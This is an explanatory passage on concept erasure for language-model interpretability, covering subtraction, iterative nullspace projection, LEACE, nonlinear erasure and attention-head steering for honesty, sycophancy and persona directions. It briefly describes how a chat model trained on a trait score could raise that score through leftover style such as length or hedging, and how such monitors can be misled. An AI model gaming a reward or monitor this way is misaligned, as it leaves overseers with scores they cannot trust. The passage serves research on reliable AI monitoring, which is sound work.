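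Researchers also need to measure the sign of a style bias. Newer reward models penalize length in one test and reward it in another, and sycophantic answers can be shorter than honest ones. Lamparth and colleagues compared 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A sycophancy direction computed from these responses would partly represent brevity, and a researcher who assumed that flattery makes answers longer would correct for length the wrong way.

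Bias substitution is less of a threat to a direction used only for monitoring. The chat model isn't trained to raise the score, so removing length doesn't make its answers more confident. But the remaining styles still make up a larger share of the direction. In the earlier invented example, v = T + 2L + H, where T is honesty, L is length and H is hedging. Removing L leaves T + H, which raises the shares of both honesty and hedging from one sixth to one half. Researchers should therefore check hedging, tone and layout again after removing length.

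Reward models and trait directions also need different tests. RewardBench 2 shows whether an edited reward model still ranks good answers above bad ones, and the answers a chat model writes after training show what the reward encourages. Neither shows what a trait direction measures. To find that out, researchers need a crossed design like the four-cell one. They also need to compare answers to the same prompt, because pooling results across prompts can hide a bias within each prompt.

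A trait score, such as one for honesty, becomes a reward when someone uses it to select answers or train the model. The chat model can then raise the score through any style that remains in the direction. The researcher also needs to measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the newly selected answers or the trained model's answers, ideally with more than one starting model.

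## Removing style from a direction

A researcher with a direction for hedging or length can subtract it from a trait direction in one line of algebra. It is much harder to find a style direction that contains none of the trait, and the more elaborate methods don't solve that problem.

### Subtracting a style direction

Let v be the trait direction and s a style direction, such as the mean activation of hedged answers minus the mean of flat ones, scaled to length 1. The subtraction is

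v′ = v − (v · s) s

The dot product gives the amount of v that lies along s, and subtracting that part leaves v′ at a right angle to s. Suppose v also has length 1 and its cosine with s is 0.6. The formula then subtracts 0.6s. By Pythagoras, v′ has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the subtraction removes 36% of v's squared length. In the data used to compute s, hedged and flat answers have the same average score on v′ because their means differ only along s, but the averages may still differ on other data.

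Style directions usually overlap. If a researcher subtracted 0.6 of a hedging direction and then 0.6 of a nearly identical direction for cautious tone, the result would contain about −0.6 of hedging. To prevent this, one takes the style directions in turn, subtracts from each the part that lies along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. With the resulting directions q₁ to qₖ, the formula becomes

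v′ = v − (v · q₁) q₁ − … − (v · qₖ) qₖ

One can also delete the style from the activation, with h′ = h − (h · s) s. For a score read at that layer, the two edits are equivalent:

h′ · v = h · v − (h · s)(s · v) = h · v′

They differ once the model continues its computation from the edited activation.

### When subtraction removes too much

A cosine of 0.6 between v and the hedging direction H can arise in two ways. The honest examples may have contained more hedges than the dishonest ones. If the honesty direction T is at right angles to H and v = 0.8T + 0.6H, removing the H component leaves 0.8T, which is pure honesty. Alternatively, v may be pure honesty, and the model's directions for honesty and hedging may overlap. Removing the H component then removes part of the honesty signal. If the activations are equally noisy in every direction, the gap between honest and dishonest answers shrinks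 by 20%, and an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.87. That loss may be acceptable, because the score no longer rises with hedging alone. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

The style direction can also contain some of the trait. Hedged answers are often more honest than flat ones, so the difference between their means may include honesty. Suppose the style direction is H + 0.5T. Its squared length is 1.25 and its dot product with v = 0.8T + 0.6H is 1, so the formula subtracts 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the style direction from v, leaving 0.4T − 0.2H.

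| Estimated hedging direction | What remains of v | Squared length discarded |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.8T | 36% |
| H + 0.5T | 0.4T − 0.2H | 80% |
| H + T | 0.1T − 0.1H | 98% |

Rescaling v′ restores its length but not the relative weights of H and T. If the style estimate is H + 0.5T, the new score penalizes hedging. If it is H + T, an honest answer with one unit of hedging scores no higher than an unhedged lie. An estimate of H + 1.33T would be parallel to v, so removing it would leave nothing.

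### Repeated deletion

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start from a style classifier instead of a difference of means. Removing one classifier's direction often isn't enough, because a new classifier can find another direction that still predicts the style. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, therefore repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the style from the activations, and call its weights w.
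2. Delete the component along w from every activation: h ← h − (h · w) w / ‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and continue until no classifier beats guessing.

One test removed the difference between words associated with men and with women from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. A small neural network still reached 85%, so much of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

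Each round may also remove something other than the style. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier for one property can give weight to a correlated property even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. In one experiment, the main task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentences with number words tended to be longer. They trained the main classifier on sentences that all had the same length label, so it had no reason to use length, and then applied iterative nullspace projection to remove length.

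The main classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, although the removal should not have affected it. It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early was also unsafe. When the two labels matched in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

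Ravfogel and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by training the classifier in each round on examples from only one class of the main task. For an honesty direction, one round would compare hedged and flat answers among honest responses only, and another among dishonest responses only, so the honesty label couldn't help predict hedging. The classifier could still pick up honesty if the hedged answers within a class were more honest than the flat ones.

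### Least-squares erasure

Removing a single direction can be enough if it is the right one. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), projecting out the difference between the class means once prevented linear classifiers from recovering the class about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and it disturbed the other word vectors less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why this works in *LEACE*, proving that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. The proof assumes a convex loss, such as the usual one for logistic regression. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss for the class's average output, which depends only on the class mean. If the means are equal, the average output is the same for every class, so always guessing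 that output does at least as well as the classifier. Iterative projection needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the difference between the means.

Many edits make the means equal, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear one that changes the activations least on average. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the style direction there, and reverses the rescaling. For a style with two classes, this amounts to

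h′ = h − k d

k = (d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

Here d is the difference between the two class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for any reason.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, and d = (1, 1). If an activation differs from the mean by (2, 0), ordinary deletion changes that difference to (1, −1). LEACE, with k = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, changes it to (1.6, −0.4). Both methods make the class means equal, but the average squared change over all activations is 2.5 for ordinary deletion and 1.6 for LEACE.

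Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on large language models by removing part-of-speech information at every layer. They fitted the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes the input to later layers. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

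The guarantee applies to averages over the whole dataset. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the share classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A retrained honesty probe could similarly depend on length again.

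*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global guarantee from one that holds within each class of the main task. Suppose long answers score 1 point higher than short ones among honest responses and 1 point lower among dishonest ones. The overall means for long and short answers can be equal even though length affects the score in both groups. The paper also points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if 90% of long answers score 1, the other 10% score −9, and all short answers score 0, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

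A variant called SPLINCE removes the style in the same sense while preserving the covariance between the activations and the main-task label. This protects the average difference between honest and dishonest answers, but it doesn't correct a bad style estimate. With H + 0.5T from the example above, hedging would still lower scores on v.

### Non-linear erasure

A nonlinear probe can detect a style even when answers with and without it have the same mean activation. For example, if long answers are split evenly between +1 and −1 along some direction and short answers lie at 0, both groups have a mean of 0, but squaring the value separates them perfectly.

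Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore match the whole distributions. They measure the similarity of two activations x and y as k = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. The distance between the two classes is then

distance² = average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 × average k between the classes

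This distance is zero if the distributions are identical. The method searches for a projection that minimizes it, and the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the style, but also more of everything else. One version applies LEACE first, because the search may leave a small difference between the means.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier non-linear methods on text representations from BERT. After erasure with the best earlier method in each test, non-linear classifiers still predicted the erased attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, and it reduced this accuracy to about chance. On a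 DeepSeek chat model's representations of biographies, with profession labels available during erasure, doing so only slightly lowered the accuracy of predicting professions.

Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly a tweet's dialect was associated with its sentiment in the data used for erasure. The stronger the association, the more sentiment information they lost by removing dialect. Non-linear methods therefore also remove trait information along with style when the two occur together.

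Researchers disagree about how much protection any non-linear method guarantees. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier methods offer only limited guarantees, and proposes an encoder and decoder with stronger guarantees. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide a property from every possible classifier without damaging the other information in the data, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

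Most trait directions don't need non-linear erasure. A difference-of-means score is linear, so equalizing the class means removes the average style gap. Non-linear erasure matters more when a neural network reads the trait or when the model's later layers process the edited activation.

### Removing what neutral text has in common

Researchers can also remove style from a direction without specifying which style to remove. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the mean over all the emotions.

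The resulting scores sometimes changed with things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the top principal components that together explained 50% of the variance. They then removed these components from every emotion vector, using the formula for several style directions. This smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, but the qualitative findings were the same with the raw vectors. The researchers think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

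Removing the directions along which neutral text varies most may not eliminate a style confound, because those directions may not be the ones that distinguish the two sides of a contrast. For example, if sad stories have shorter sentences than happy ones, but sentence length explains little of the variance in neutral text, the method leaves the confound in place.

The method can also remove part of the target. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applied it with 12,810 neutral examples and warns that it may discard information about sentiment. The risk may be greater for traits of a chat model. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary assistant responses also vary along the main dimensions that separate one character from another. Deleting the top half of that variance could therefore remove much of a persona trait.

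Follow-up studies haven't yet shown how much the cleaning helps. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) cleaned its vectors using 250 neutral stories, then ranked 23 emotions by their scores on held-out stories. The correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the uncleaned vectors, so the result doesn't show whether the cleaning helped. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had to reconstruct the neutral transcripts because Anthropic didn't publish them. It also keeps the raw vectors to show where the cleaning changes the results.

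### Editing the vector or the hidden states

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared removal from a steering vector with removal from the model's activations. They steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward or away from risk. They measured behaviour in two gambling tasks and self-report with two questionnaires.

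Some steering vectors came from task instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", and others from the model's own risky and cautious choices. The researchers built 12 "shortcut" directions for surface features such as task wording, quantities and response format. After they subtracted these from the steering vectors, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Most of the loss for the instruction vectors came from the quantity directions. The remaining effect of the instruction vectors was not clearly larger than that of random vectors at any steering strength.

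The 68% of the original effect that was removed may not all have been spurious. In the card task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so a preference for larger numbers is partly risk-taking itself, and the researchers acknowledge that such cues may belong to the intended policy. They argue that the remaining 32% would be too large if they missed any shortcuts, but it would be too small if the shortcut direction contains some risk-taking, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real effect.

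To remove a direction from the hidden states, they applied the same formula to every token at every layer while the steered model ran. The table shows how much of the steering effect remained after they removed the same kind of direction in each place.

| Steering effect | Directions removed | Removed from the vector | Removed from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on behaviour | Those from the model's own choices | 92% | 61% |
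| Own choices on behaviour | Those from instructions | 92% | 40% |
| All methods on self-report | The 12 shortcuts | 64–66% | −11% |

Removing random subspaces of the same rank from the hidden states left 99% of steering's effect on self-report, so the collapse in the last result is specific to the shortcut directions. But removing the shortcut directions also changed the model's answers without any steering. The model may need its directions for numbers and response format to answer a questionnaire at all. If so, the collapse is weak evidence about what the steering vectors contained.

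Editing the vector is a better test of whether a steering direction relies on style than editing the hidden states. Editing the hidden states shows whether the model needs the deleted directions anywhere in its computation, including in parts unrelated to the trait.

### Steering only a few attention heads

Another option is to intervene in fewer places. *Steering at the Source* looked for the attention heads that contribute most to persona vectors. The contribution of a head is the dot product of two vectors:

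contribution = (difference of means in the head's output) · (difference of means in the whole attention layer's output)

In both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same three heads in a single layer ranked highest for all six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate. In Qwen, switching off the top heads while the model was prompted to adopt the persona sharply reduced the trait score but left the text's coherence and the model's MMLU score about the same.

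The researchers then compared steering only these heads with steering the residual stream and other sites. For each site, they calculated the average trait score it could achieve while an LLM judge rated coherence at least 80 out of 100. Steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. When they steered Qwen toward humour, for example, the score was 60.7 for the heads and 17.8 for the residual stream after the layer. The exceptions in Llama were increasing the three safety-related traits. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3 and steering the heads scored 38.5.

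The paper calls these "style modulation heads", but steering them doesn't separate style from the trait. The vector for each head is still a difference of means between the same two sets of responses, so it includes any style that the head carries. Because the same heads are involved in both sycophancy and humour, they may carry more shared style than the rest of the network. The method is useful for keeping steered text coherent, but there is no evidence yet that it gives a cleaner measure of a trait. The heads may also be harder to isolate in larger models, since they were spread over several layers in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

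### When to change the data first

To estimate a clean style direction, a researcher needs examples that differ in style but not in the trait. A researcher who can produce these can often also produce examples that differ in the trait but not in style, and a trait direction estimated from those has less style to remove. Kumar and colleagues likewise recommend counterfactual data, in which a person or a set of rules changes only the unwanted feature. Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout played a similar role for evaluation awareness.

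Better data are essential when trait and style almost always occur together. If every sycophantic answer is long and every candid one is short, no projection can separate sycophancy from length. Subtraction is more useful when style examples are easy to make but matched trait examples are hard to get, as with lies that a model tells on its own initiative. A researcher could ask for short and long answers to neutral questions, compute a length direction from those answers, and subtract it from the deception direction. Length probes often fail on new datasets, so the researcher has to check that the direction still tracks length in the deceptive answers.

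Sometimes the style is part of the trait. Flattery is usually warm, and removing warmth from a flattery direction may leave a direction for cold, exaggerated praise, which is rarer and less persuasive. Removing warmth helps when a monitor should ignore kind but honest replies, but a researcher studying how flattery affects users probably needs to keep it. Reporting both the raw and the cleaned direction lets readers see how much the choice matters.

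### Checks after removal

The most important check is to repeat the original held-out test and add one in which trait and style vary separately. If the cleaned honesty direction still ranks short honest answers above long, hedged lies, the subtraction has probably helped. If its AUROC falls only on the original test, where honest answers were also longer, the subtraction may just have removed length as a misleading cue. The style examples should also be new, since subtraction guarantees equal average scores on the old ones.

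Kumar and colleagues propose testing the removal on a classifier that doesn't use the unwanted feature. For trait directions, one could take a direction from carefully matched pairs and subtract the same style directions from it. If the direction changes a lot, the style directions probably contain some of the trait, or the trait and the style overlap in the model.

To test whether the effect is specific to the style directions, one can delete a random subspace of equal rank and compare the results. This control is easy to pass because random directions barely overlap with the trait direction. A stricter control deletes directions for an unrelated property, such as topic, that overlap with the trait direction about as much as the style directions do.

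Finally, the researcher should measure the styles that the subtraction didn't target, because correcting for one feature can shift the bias to another, as Fein and colleagues note for reward models. The researcher can compare answers that share a prompt and a trait label, checking whether the cleaned score rises or falls with the number of hedges, lists and friendly phrases. The check should also cover the targeted style. If an honesty score now falls as hedging increases, the hedging direction probably contained some honesty.
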